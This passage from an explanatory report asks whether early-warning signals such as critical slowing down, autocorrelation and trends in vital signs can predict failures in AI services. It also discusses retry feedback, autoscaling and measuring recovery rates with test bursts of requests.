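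Autocorrelation can also fail in a heavily damped system, where every movement is slow. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that autocorrelation in such a system is close to 1 long before the tipping point, so it has almost no room to rise. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### What carries over to AI services

Critical slowing down is a poor candidate for predicting changes in an assistant's audited error rate. The theory applies when a force that pulls the metric back to normal gradually weakens. An assistant built on a fixed model usually has no such force, because a wrong answer to one customer does not affect the answer to the next. Its error rate moves when the questions change or somebody changes the system, and neither is a recovery from a disturbance. Many of the failures with published dates began with a new release or a configuration change. These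 resemble a drone's collision or a step change in a lake's surroundings, which the theory does not cover.

The idea is more promising for the parts of an AI service that have feedback. When requests time out, for example, users' software often sends them again, which adds load and slows the recovery from the next surge. Controllers that add servers, and agents that build on their own earlier outputs, also carry the effects of a disturbance into the next period. Computing infrastructure can supply readings every second, as the drones did. But none of the studies above tested an AI service, so an operator would have to confirm that the signal exists before relying on it.

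Engineers can measure the recovery rate more directly than by waiting for the variance to rise. They can send a short burst of extra requests to a test copy of the service and time its return to normal. In the server controller example, a disturbance of 100 milliseconds would shrink to 37 milliseconds after an hour at the healthy recovery rate, but only to 78 at the slowest. If the burst is large compared with the usual fluctuations, a few repetitions measure the recovery rate better than weeks of passive monitoring.

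The hospital results are mainly useful for choosing which features to try. They favour a slope across several readings rather than the latest change, and suggest also testing the worst reading so far. The size of the gain may not carry over to AI systems. Trends may be less useful there than for patients, because an infection can keep worsening on its own for hours, while an unchanged model has no such internal process. However, the hospital results understate how useful trends are, because nurses and doctors treat patients who are getting worse and so prevent some of the events a trend would have predicted.

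If adding a slope improved the AUC for AI incidents by 0.013, as it did for the average vital sign, an operator would need about 750 incidents to have a good chance of detecting the gain. A larger gain is more likely when the cause of a decline persists, as an illness does. The cause may also have persisted in the case of the server forecasts at ING.
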